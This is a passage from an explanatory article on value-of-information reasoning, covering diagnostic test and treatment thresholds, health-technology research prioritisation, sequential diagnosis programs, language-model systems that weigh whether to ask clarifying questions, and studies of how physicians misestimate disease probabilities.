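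Separate credit for asking a question makes sense when the case ends there, as in the single-answer benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. The evaluator should then give the question the average score that the best decision after the reply would earn, minus the cost of asking. For the patient at 10%, that is 5.3 on the original scale, against 0 for either treating him or sending him home. For the patient at 60%, it is 1 point less than the score for treating him immediately.

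This credit has to be for the expected effect, because a single case can be misleading. Of 1,000 patients with a 5% chance of pneumonia, 765 test negative and are treated as they would have been without the test. The other 235 get antibiotics they would not otherwise have had, and 190 of them don't have pneumonia. The test therefore usually doesn't change a patient's treatment, and when it does, the change is usually for the worse. It is still worth 2.15 per patient, because each of the 45 patients whose pneumonia it detects gains nine times what a patient with a false alarm loses. A grader that rewarded every changed decision would also reward the 190 false alarms.

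### From one patient to a population

Health economists use the same reasoning to decide whether more research is worth paying for. Here the unknown is how well a treatment works rather than whether a patient is sick, the decision is whether a health system should adopt the treatment, and the test is a clinical trial. Claxton (1999), in *Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information*, applied the approach to the regulation of new drugs. Claxton cites Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, who had developed the methods for business decisions about forty years earlier.

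Write *θ* for the unknown facts, *d* for the available decisions and *NB*(*d*, *θ*) for the net benefit of a decision if the facts are *θ*. Net benefit is usually the health gained, converted into money, minus the cost. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is

$$\text{EVPI} = E_{\theta}\big[\max_d NB(d,\theta)\big] - \max_d E_{\theta}\big[NB(d,\theta)\big]$$

In the first term the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the best decision for them. In the second she has to pick one decision now, for all the facts that might be true. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) replaces perfect knowledge with the data *X* from a study of a particular size and design:

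$$\text{EVSI} = E_{X}\big[\max_d E_{\theta \mid X}[NB(d,\theta)]\big] - \max_d E_{\theta}\big[NB(d,\theta)\big]$$

For the pneumonia patient at 10%, the EVPI is 9 and the EVSI of the test is 6.3. Subtracting the cost of the test from the EVSI gives the *expected net benefit of sampling*, which is 5.3 for this patient.

A patient's test result informs one decision, but a trial's result can inform the treatment of every later patient at no extra cost. Economists therefore multiply the information's value per patient by the number of people who could benefit while the treatment is in use. If even perfect information would be worth less than the research would cost, the research isn't worth doing. If it would be worth more, that alone doesn't justify a trial, because a real trial provides only part of that information and someone has to work out how much.

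Claxton illustrates this with four versions of an invented treatment. On current evidence, it costs $5,000 more than the old one and adds 0.2 *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, each equal to a year in full health. If a QALY is worth $30,000, the treatment has an expected net benefit of $1,000 per patient, so adopting it is the best choice on that evidence. The versions differ in how good the evidence is, what it costs to enrol a patient in a trial and how many people need the treatment in each of the next five years.

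| Existing evidence | Cost per trial patient | Patients a year | EVPI | Best trial size | Expected net benefit of that trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Higher | 1,000 | $9.2 million | 398 | $1.2 million |
| Better | Lower | 1,000 | $9.2 million | 508 | $1.6 million |
| Weaker | Lower | 1,000 | $16.4 million | 580 | $7.6 million |
| Weaker | Lower | 5,000 | $81.8 million | 1,754 | $58.2 million |

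These net benefits exclude a trial's fixed costs. In the first version, fixed costs above $1.2 million would make the trial a waste of money, even though perfect information is worth over $9 million.

If a QALY is worth $50,000 in the same version, perfect information becomes slightly more valuable, at $9.8 million, but no trial is worth running. The treatment's expected advantage has risen from $1,000 to $5,000 per patient, so an affordable trial is less likely to overturn the case for adopting it. Similarly, when a patient's probability of disease moves away from the treatment threshold, a mistake would still be expensive, but the available test is less likely to prevent one.

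Claxton criticized the standard way of choosing a trial's size. Researchers set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, decide what difference between treatments they want to detect, and calculate how many patients they need. The calculation ignores the cost of enrolling another patient, so in Claxton's view it implicitly places an infinite value on information. A reward that doesn't penalize a model for asking questions has the same fault. Claxton wanted regulators to accept a claim about a drug once further evidence would cost more than it was worth, which could mean a very large trial for one drug and no new trial for another.

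Health systems can also adopt a treatment while they study it. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (2007) compares this with adopting the treatment without further evidence and with waiting until a trial is finished. If withdrawing a treatment is costly, research done after adoption is worth less, because unfavorable results are harder to act on.

ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, published two reports on these methods in 2020. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, by Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, is for people who decide which treatments or studies to fund, and *Value of Information Analytical Methods* covers the calculations. The value of perfect information is fairly easy to estimate once an analyst has a model that represents the uncertainty in every input. The value of sample information is harder to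 estimate because the analyst has to simulate many possible results of a proposed study and find the best decision after each.

### How far health agencies have used it

In *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (2005), Claxton, Eggington and colleagues tested the method for NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to use. Until then, NICE's committees had generally recommended research without this kind of formal analysis. The team reanalysed six existing assessments and finished the core work within four weeks. Perfect information was worth £2.8 million for liquid-based cytology, a technique for cervical screening, and as much as £865 million for drugs that prevent further strokes and heart attacks. The pilot indicated that more research on the screening technique should not be a priority, while research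 on the drugs for stroke patients should go ahead.

Few analysts took up value-of-information analysis. Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne (2015), in *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments*, found that of 203 British assessments with an economic model from 2004 to 2013, only 25 (12%) used any value-of-information method. Only four estimated the value of sample information, which a funder needs to judge a particular trial. Espinoza and Gauthier (2022), in *Use of Value of Information*, found that the methods were still rarely used in reports from 2014 to 2022. They point out that the Cancer Drugs Fund, which relies on collecting further evidence about drugs whose benefit is uncertain, doesn't require an estimate of what that evidence would be worth.

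Research funders have mostly relied on judgement too. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, observe that experts and other interested parties usually set priorities by consensus, which can be opaque and open to pressure from special interests. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* describes a US pilot that added value-of-research estimates to the review of proposed cancer trials.

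Some countries now require value of information analysis. In *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis* (2024), Grimm, Glynn and colleagues compared Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway, and found that only the Netherlands required it, from October 2024. Portugal, which they didn't cover, has had a similar rule since 2020. According to *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal* (Soares, Perelman and colleagues, 2026), every company that seeks public funding for a drug there must estimate the value of perfect information for all eligible patients over up to ten years. Companies must also find the price at which that value drops below the cost of further research, unless their proposed price is already lower. A cheaper drug is more clearly worth buying, so there is less reason to pay for a study of it.

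During Portugal's public consultation, stakeholders complained that the new guide as a whole demanded too much. Soares and colleagues reply that companies can easily get the value of perfect information from the models they already have. The guide requires only this overall figure, which measures how much the uncertainty matters but doesn't identify its source. Separate values for individual inputs, such as the drug's effect on survival, would show which study to run, but the guide leaves them optional because they are complex to calculate. Soares and colleagues know of no major problems with the guide since 2020, but nobody has set out to collect evidence on how it works in practice.

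Value of information analysis has been slow to catch on, only partly because the mathematics is difficult. In *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*, Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues followed an attempt to use the method in the Netherlands, where officials were comparing two kinds of X-ray imaging for breast cancer screening. Analysts and policymakers lacked some of the necessary skills, attitudes got in the way, and the organizations weren't ready to use the results. Some obstacles arose earlier, in defining the assessment's purpose and building the economic model.

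The NICE pilot had run into the same difficulty. Claxton and colleagues found too few people trained to do the analysis, but they thought it was harder to set up the decision, combine the evidence and describe its uncertainty. Leaving out one alternative treatment, for example, could greatly change the value of further research even if it didn't change which treatment NICE recommended. A developer who wants to put a value on a chatbot's questions faces similar problems. The threshold formulas take a few lines, but someone still has to list the actions open to the patient, value their outcomes and estimate how often sick and healthy people would give each reply.

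## Choosing among many questions and deciding when to stop

A doctor usually has dozens of questions and tests to choose from, and she can choose again after every result. She therefore needs a rule for picking the next question or test and another for deciding when to stop.

The mathematics of stopping goes back to Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on inspecting military supplies in the United States during the Second World War. Wald showed that an inspector deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of shells needs fewer tests on average if he reviews the evidence after each one than if he fixes the number in advance. The inspector calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good. He rejects the batch if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise tests another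 shell.

The costs determine where the limits should be, because the inspector should continue only while he expects to gain more from further testing than it costs. For a doctor with beliefs *b* about a patient, the value of the best plan is

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a EU(a \mid b),\ \max_q \big(E_y[V(b_y)] - k_q\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the expected utility of taking the best final action *a* now. In the second, she asks question *q*, which subtracts *k* from her utility, and gets a reply *y*, which changes her beliefs to *b*<sub>y</sub>. *V* appears on both sides because after the reply she again chooses between acting and asking.

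Later steps can change whether the first one is worthwhile. In the pneumonia example, a single test, counted as a loss of 1, was not worth ordering for a patient with a 3% chance of pneumonia. Suppose the doctor can follow it with a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's. She orders the second test only if the first is positive, and prescribes antibiotics only if both are. Among 1,000 such patients, about 24 sick ones get treated, for a gain of 2,187, and about 39 healthy ones get needless antibiotics, for a loss of 388. The 1,221 tests add a loss of 1,221. The net gain is 578, or about 0.58 per patient, so the first test is now worth ordering.

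### Looking only one step ahead

Working out every possible sequence of questions quickly becomes impractical. *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) gives an example with ten diseases and one specific test for each, which allows about 30,000 sequences of five tests. Most programs therefore score each question as if they had to make the final decision straight after the reply. Decision analysts call this shortcut *myopic*.

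If the probabilities are accurate, one-step scoring never stops too late, because a question worth asking when the doctor must decide right after the answer is still worth asking when the doctor can ask more. But it can stop too early and miss much of the benefit of further questions.

Suppose a disease is present exactly when one of two markers is positive and the other is negative. Each marker is positive in half of all patients, independently of the other, so half of the patients are sick. If marker A is positive, the patient is sick only if B is negative, and if A is negative, the patient is sick only if B is positive. Either way, the chance of disease is still 50%. The same is true of testing B alone, but testing both markers shows whether the patient is sick.

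With the pneumonia scores (a gain of 90 for treating a sick patient and a loss of 10 for treating a healthy one), treating everyone gains 40 per patient. Measuring both markers, with 1 point deducted for each, and treating only the sick gains 45 − 2 = 43. One-step scoring values each marker at 0, less than the point deducted for measuring it, so the program stops and treats everyone. Looking two steps ahead would solve this, but would fail if the disease depended in the same way on three markers. Few diseases are like this, but many test results mean little until a second one arrives, and one-step scoring tends to undervalue them.

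### Early diagnostic programs

Gorry wrote a program at MIT that made these calculations for real cases. The user had to enter the possible diseases and their prior probabilities, how often each disease produces each sign, the price of each test, and the loss from each possible misdiagnosis. The losses had to be in the same units as the prices, and ten diseases would require 90 of them.

The program updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the doctor reported a new sign. It then compared the expected loss from diagnosing at once with the price of each available test plus the expected loss after it. It requested the test with the lowest total, or gave its diagnosis if no test was worth its price. The doctor could overrule a request, and the program could then suggest its second choice.

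Users could set how many tests ahead the program looked and make it ignore tests relevant only to diseases below a chosen probability. Gorry warned that such limits could lead to worse choices. For a man with a 3% chance of a heart attack, for example, a 5% cut-off would make the program ignore every test specific to heart attacks, however large the loss from missing one. The program did consider seriousness when a patient's signs pointed to separate illnesses. It multiplied each disease's probability by a measure of its seriousness to decide which group of signs to investigate first, so it could follow up a sign associated with cancer before the signs of a cold.

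In *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Gorry (1967) tried the program on congenital heart disease and primary bone tumours. Gorry concluded that such a program could be of considerable value and that choosing tests one at a time during the session was a clear advantage. Gorry and the physician Octo Barnett then presented the method to doctors in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (1968), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The heart disease work also appeared separately in *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (1968).

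Pathfinder, which David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz, Bharat Nathwani and others developed from the 1980s, helped pathologists diagnose more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. It also considered one feature at a time when recommending what to look for next under the microscope. In a 1992 evaluation, Heckerman and Nathwani compared a version that treated the features as independent with one that represented how they depend on each other. The second version did better, and was at least as accurate as the expert who had supplied its knowledge.

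### Letting a language model supply the probabilities

Both programs depended on experts to provide hundreds of probabilities. A language model can produce rough ones for almost any case, so several research groups have revived the method with a model in the expert's place. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, use it without any extra training. In their medical task, each turn goes as follows:

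1. The model assigns a probability to each candidate diagnosis, based on the conversation so far.
2. It writes five yes-or-no questions.
3. For each question, it predicts how a patient with each diagnosis would reply.
4. It estimates the probabilities again for each possible reply, which gives the expected score of the best diagnosis after that reply.
5. The program averages these scores over the replies, then subtracts the expected score of answering now and the price of the question.
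6. It asks the question with the highest result, or commits to the best diagnosis if no result is above zero.

Dong and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with 100 animals, where a right answer earns a reward of 1, and on diagnosis from real doctor–patient chats with 15 possible diseases, where a right answer earns a reward of 10. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model states a certain level of confidence.

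In one medical case, the method that stops at 90% confidence stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The program estimated that another question was still worth 0.70, or 14 times the 0.05 penalty for asking it. The value-of-information method asked thirteen questions and diagnosed constipation. In one animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions, while the confidence method took seventeen to reach the same animal. A confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes, so a developer has to choose a new one for each task and question penalty.

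On the medical cases alone, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the results differed greatly between the two models tested. With the calculation, GPT-4.1 got 78% of the diagnoses right after about eight questions, compared with 65% when it stopped at 90% confidence. But it also got 78% right when it always asked ten questions, so the calculation saved only about two questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 50% right with the calculation, after about seven questions, and only 30% when it always asked ten. Since it did better with fewer questions, it must have gained mainly from choosing better ones.

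*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to requests that have no fixed list of possible answers. In the paper's question-answering experiments, a system called REVOIR writes five guesses at what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts five questions and simulates how the user would reply to each one if each guess were true. For each reply, it updates the weights, drafts an answer and has a model grade it. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected grade after asking, minus a penalty for making the user read and reply, is higher than the expected grade for answering now.

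REVOIR was tested on two tasks, neither of them medical. In one, an assistant cooks in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

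The other test consists of ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. In some runs the user could correct an unsatisfactory answer, and REVOIR included this possibility in its calculation. With the largest allowance for long messages, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When corrections were possible, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections. Asking fewer questions and relying on corrections makes sense for a question about a film, but a man with chest pain may not find out that the advice was wrong until it is too late, so a medical system shouldn't assume that its user will correct it.

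Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary agents that reason in writing and then decide for themselves whether to ask. With GPT-5.4-mini, these agents asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and more reasoning did not consistently improve their answers. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suspect that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

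But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering at once than any method that asked questions, because it listed the actors from several versions of the film and the grading didn't penalize long answers. A chatbot could similarly tell the man to call an ambulance if the tightness comes on with effort, and what to do if it doesn't. Asking him first adds little if both pieces of advice are short and he can tell which applies to him.

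### Information that no decision depends on

Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, which measures how much a reply should reduce uncertainty, whatever the decision. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. If *b*(*θ*) is the probability of possibility *θ*, the entropy and the expected information gain of a question are

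$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta), \qquad \text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - E_y[H(b_y)]$$

Suppose a patient with a cough has a 45% chance of virus A, a 45% chance of virus B and a 10% chance of bacterial pneumonia. Neither virus needs treatment. One available test is a swab that distinguishes the two viruses perfectly but shows A or B at random if the patient has pneumonia. The other is the pneumonia test described earlier.

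| | Virus swab | Pneumonia test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.90 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Value of information, before the price | 0 | 6.3 |

The swab removes about two thirds of the uncertainty, but the chance of pneumonia stays at 10% whatever the result, so it can't improve the treatment. A system that maximizes information gain would still order it first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that information gain is a special case of value of information, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability the system gave to the true answer. Information gain would therefore suit a system whose only job was to state good probabilities.

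A version of REVOIR that differs only in seeking information gain was also tested. With Llama-3.1-8B and final answers, it asked up to 9.1 questions and its best correctness score was 0.540 out of 1, compared with 5.6 questions and 0.553 for REVOIR. Answering without any questions scored 0.495, so REVOIR was only slightly more correct than the information-gain version, and its main advantage was that it asked fewer questions. An ordinary agent that generated 20 attempts at each turn and took a vote scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but processed more than three times as much text.

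In *The Curious Language Model*, Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) use information gain for diagnosis. A model playing a doctor starts with no information about a simulated patient and has a limited budget. Each turn, it can use 1 unit to reason in writing or search Wikipedia, 2 to ask the patient a question, or 3 to order a laboratory test. The researchers call these amounts largely arbitrary. Their program, CuriosiTree, considers five possible actions of each kind. It scores an action higher if it should rule out more of the current diagnoses, and subtracts a tenth of the units the action uses. It commits once the leading diagnosis reaches a set probability, and abstains if the budget runs out first.

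Cooper and colleagues ran ten diagnoses 50 times each with Llama-3.1-70B. On lupus, the case they describe in detail, CuriosiTree was right more often than a program that picked actions at random or one in which the model rated the actions itself. Models that could only reason, or only search Wikipedia, never reached the correct diagnosis. One weakness of the score in medical use is that it counts ruling out acid reflux as much as ruling out a heart attack.

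The stopping rule has a similar problem. In the lupus runs, CuriosiTree took 95 reasoning steps before its final diagnosis. The leading diagnosis stayed the same in 84% of those steps, and uncertainty fell in 62%. Reasoning can bring out what earlier replies imply, but it adds no new facts about the patient. A model that stops at a set confidence level could therefore reach that level by reasoning further when it should have asked another question. When the model rated its own options, it mostly chose to reason.

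### How people decide whether to ask

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether people make a similar trade-off. In the first of two experiments, 125 participants chose replies to questions, such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only one kind of drink or ask what the customer wanted. When the full list was long, participants asked more often if they were unsure of the customer's taste. When it was short, they tended to list everything, and uncertainty didn't noticeably affect how often they asked.

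Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with *expected regret*, another name for the expected value of perfect information. If a short reply has a 49% chance of covering the wrong drinks, its expected regret is 0.49 on a scale where the ideal reply is worth 1. Listing everything avoids that risk but takes effort, which their fitted model puts at 0.32 for a long list and 0.11 for a short one. Both are below 0.49, so listing everything is the better choice, and the effort it takes is the expected regret. In the model, the chance of asking rises smoothly with this regret and passes 50% at 0.18. The model fitted the choices better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the effort.

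In the second experiment, participants received instructions and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The rating for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two possible cabinets or doors instead of one, and a third made no further difference. Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only about 4.5 points, so participants responded much more to being unsure than to how serious a mistake would be. A system that learns when to ask by imitating people might learn the same tendency, which would be a poor guide when mistakes are dangerous.

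### When the model's probabilities are wrong

Every step of the calculation relies on probabilities that the model supplies. Dong and colleagues found that the stated probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses. They also varied the price of a question for Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared their method with the best of several alternatives, after tuning those separately at each price. The scores combine the animal and medical tasks:

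| Price per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The paper's appendix gives lower scores for what seem to be the same settings, so the margins are only rough. At 0.20, the best alternative was to ask nothing. With accurate probabilities, the value-of-information method couldn't do worse than that on average, because it would ask only when asking would raise its expected score and would otherwise answer at once. Unless the result is due to chance, the model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Developers can check for the same problem by comparing their own systems with a version that never asks.

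One possible cause is the way the model predicts replies. In the medical task, the prompt tells it to give a plain yes or no for each disease, based on the typical case. But real patients often lack a typical symptom or have it for another reason. If the program treats the predicted yes or no as conclusive, it will overvalue the question.

If a model's estimates of the value of five questions contain random errors, the question with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overvalued. A program that picks that question will therefore sometimes ask when it should stop, and this error matters most when questions are expensive.

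Simulated replies can also be too similar, and a question looks worthless if every simulated patient answers it the same way. Cooper and colleagues found that their model's replies varied much less than its own list of diagnoses implied. They corrected for this by simulating replies separately for each leading diagnosis. That doesn't help if the true diagnosis isn't on the list, because the program assigns no value to a question that would reveal it.

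Some errors in a system's model of the user do less damage. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had their simulated user give unhelpful replies to a fifth of the questions, such as "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR's model of the user didn't allow for. When the answer was final, REVOIR still scored higher than the other methods with both AI models they tried. An unhelpful reply wastes a question but shouldn't change the system's beliefs much.

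Counting the same evidence more than once is more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot asks a patient with a 3% chance of pneumonia about one symptom in three different ways, and he says yes each time. If the symptom is as accurate a sign as the pneumonia test, the first yes raises the probability to 12%, and the other two should not change it. If the chatbot treats the three answers as independent evidence, it calculates 74%. Because this is above the test-treatment threshold of 41.2%, the chatbot would stop and recommend antibiotics, although at the true 12% the patient should have the test. Gorry's program had a routine for entering which signs depend on each other, but a chatbot has to recognize on its own that it has repeated a question.

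## Why doctors did not act at the calculated thresholds

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat someone for tuberculosis before a laboratory can confirm it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews five studies of this decision. Calculations that weigh the harm of the disease against the harm of the drugs favor treatment once the probability of tuberculosis reaches about 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. To calculate a threshold and act on it, a doctor needs accurate probabilities, settled values and a sound description of the problem. Researchers have found problems with all three, and with doctors' desire for tests.

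### Estimates of probability

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a paper survey of 553 American primary care practitioners, just over half of them still in training. For each of four short cases, the practitioners estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians used published studies to agree on the right answers.

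| Case and test | Before the test: median estimate (evidence) | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

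All twelve medians are too high, mostly because practitioners' estimates were already too high before the test. Morgan and colleagues separated the initial estimate from the update by calculating each practitioner's *likelihood ratio*, the odds of disease after a result divided by the odds before it. For a negative chest X-ray, the median ratio was 0.3, the same as in the evidence. But a practitioner who starts at 80% and updates correctly still ends at 57%, while one who starts at 33% ends at 14%.

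Practitioners also misjudged how much other test results should change the odds of disease. A positive exercise test should multiply the odds of heart disease by 2 to 2.7, but the practitioners multiplied them by 21. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer by at least three quarters, but the typical practitioner left them unchanged. One question included every number needed to work out the answer. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 1 sick person and about 50 healthy ones test positive, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease, but the median answer was 95%.

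Wrong probabilities don't always lead to the wrong treatment. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics. The scores used earlier for pneumonia give a treatment threshold of 10%, and the evidence puts the chance of pneumonia after a negative X-ray at 10–19%, so by those scores they would have been right. The X-ray would then have been pointless, because its result could not have changed the decision. The urine case is harder to defend. The patient was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. After a positive culture, 71% would have given him antibiotics, although his chance of an infection that needed them was at most 8.3%.

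Overestimating the chance of disease can reduce testing as well as increase it. A doctor can treat at once when she should test first, as in the earlier pneumonia example. She can also test a patient who should go home, for instance if his true chance of disease is 2% and she believes it is 10%.

Some of the practitioners may have been thinking of the sicker patients they see in teaching hospitals. Others may not use numbers at all; one told the researchers that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine".

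*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar survey of 414 family doctors in Istanbul, which found overestimates in all six cases. The median doctor gave a woman with a positive cervical smear a 50% chance of cancer, but the reference answer was 0.14%. Not every reference answer is reliable, though. For a patient with suspected COVID-19 and a negative swab, it was 0.04%, down from about 50% before the test. A drop that large would require a swab that misses fewer than 1 infection in 1,000.

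A developer who rewards a model for matching clinicians' estimates of how likely a diagnosis is will therefore teach it to overestimate. It is safer to score the model's probabilities against the confirmed diagnoses of patients like those it will serve. Clinicians' judgement is more useful for deciding how bad each mistake would be, which no outcome can settle.

### Benefit, harm and regret

That judgement is also hard to infer from what doctors do. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, 39 of them practising physicians, six vignettes in which no further test was available. Three described a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), always with a probability of 50%. The other three described a possible relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia. Within each set, the researchers varied the ratio of benefit to harm, which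 changed the threshold. Before the first vignette in each set, they told participants the calculated threshold and that treatment was justified above it.

They then compared the decisions with three models. The expected-utility model is Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, with benefit *B* and harm *H* taken from the medical literature. The regret model keeps the formula but replaces these with the doctor's feelings. On one scale participants marked how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who needed it (*B*<sub>r</sub>), and on another how much they would regret harming a patient who didn't (*H*<sub>r</sub>). The *regret threshold* is

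$$T_{\text{regret}} = \frac{1}{1 + B_r/H_r}$$

A doctor who marks 40 for the missed patient and 60 for the needless harm has a regret threshold of 60%.

The dual-processing model comes from the psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and analytical. It starts from the expected-utility threshold and shifts it:

$$T_{\text{dual}} = T_{\text{EU}}\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)} \cdot \frac{H_r}{H}\left(1 - \frac{B_r}{H_r}\right)\right]$$

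Here γ runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly intuition influences the decision. The researchers set it to the distance between the regret threshold and the expected-utility threshold, divided by the expected-utility threshold. If a doctor's expected-utility threshold is 40% and her regret threshold is 60%, γ is 0.5. If she also feels that the harm is as large as the literature reports, her dual-processing threshold is about 47%.

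| Vignette | Chose treatment | Agreed with expected utility | Agreed with regret | Agreed with dual-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, low threshold | 41 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Embolism, base case | 40 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Embolism, high threshold | 16 | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Leukaemia, low threshold | 36 | 36 | 23 | 33 |
| Leukaemia, base case | 27 | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Leukaemia, high threshold | 8 | 8 | 25 | 40 |

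Fewer doctors chose to treat as the benefit of treatment shrank relative to its harm, so they did respond to the quantities in the formula. But the second and third columns are identical, which means the calculated threshold favoured treatment in all six vignettes. In the two high-threshold cases, most of the doctors withheld a treatment that the calculation supported.

The expected utility model matched 68% of the 246 decisions, the regret model 76% and the dual-processing model 85%. The odds of agreement with the dual-processing model were 2.61 times those for expected utility (95% confidence interval 1.67–4.08) and 1.75 times those for regret (1.11–2.77). The paper's abstract and results both swap 2.61 and 1.75, but only the order given here fits the confidence intervals and the counts.

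The comparison was somewhat uneven because the regret and dual-processing models use each doctor's own ratings, while expected utility applies one threshold per vignette to every doctor. A doctor who has already decided not to treat may give ratings that fit that decision. The dual-processing model also did worst in the embolism case with the greatest benefit, where it predicted that 11 of the 41 doctors would not treat, but all of them did.

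The tuberculosis studies suggest that regret explains little of the gap between intuitive and calculated thresholds. In Rwanda, 28 health professionals gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5%. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%, close to the 2.7% from published figures, so they had not misjudged the harms. Adding cost and regret raised the calculated threshold to 11.9%, still far below the intuitive one. Among 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, whose intuitive threshold was 25%, adding cost and regret lowered the calculated threshold from 2.9% to 2.0%. De Rooij and colleagues think that clinicians count harm they cause as worse than harm they allow, and that pressure on scarce resources and other unmeasured factors also play a part.

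Rearranging the threshold formula gives the cost ratio that a threshold *p*\* implies:

$$\frac{B}{H} = \frac{1-p^*}{p^*}$$

A threshold of 2.7% implies that missing a case of tuberculosis is 36 times as bad as giving a needless course of drugs, while a threshold of 52.5% implies that missing a case is slightly less bad than giving the needless course. Few of the Rwandan professionals would have agreed with the second valuation if asked directly, so a developer should ask clinicians and patients to value the outcomes and calculate the threshold from their answers, instead of asking them for a threshold. The developer also has to decide whose regret counts, because a doctor may feel worse about a death caused by drugs she prescribed than about one caused by the disease, but the patient loses as much either way.

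### Different thresholds from the same doctors

Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, studied the use of drugs that prevent blood clots in hospital patients. They surveyed 214 doctors and examined the records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals. The median doctor called a 5% risk of a clot "high", but in the records, patients with a predicted risk of 1.25% were as likely as not to get the drugs. A decision analysis put the threshold for giving the drugs at 1% if a year in full health is worth $100,000, and at 0.3% if cost is ignored.

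| How the threshold was found | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' stated view | 5% | 19 |
| Doctors' prescriptions | 1.25% | 79 |
| Calculation with costs | 1% | 99 |
| Calculation without costs | 0.3% | 332 |

The survey also asked how many patients the doctors would be willing to treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50, which implies a threshold of about 4.3% for drugs that prevent 46% of clots. The paper reports 5.4%, which doesn't follow from the method it describes. Even the 1.25% threshold only roughly summarizes what doctors did, since they gave the drugs to 61% of patients, although only 26% had a predicted risk that high.

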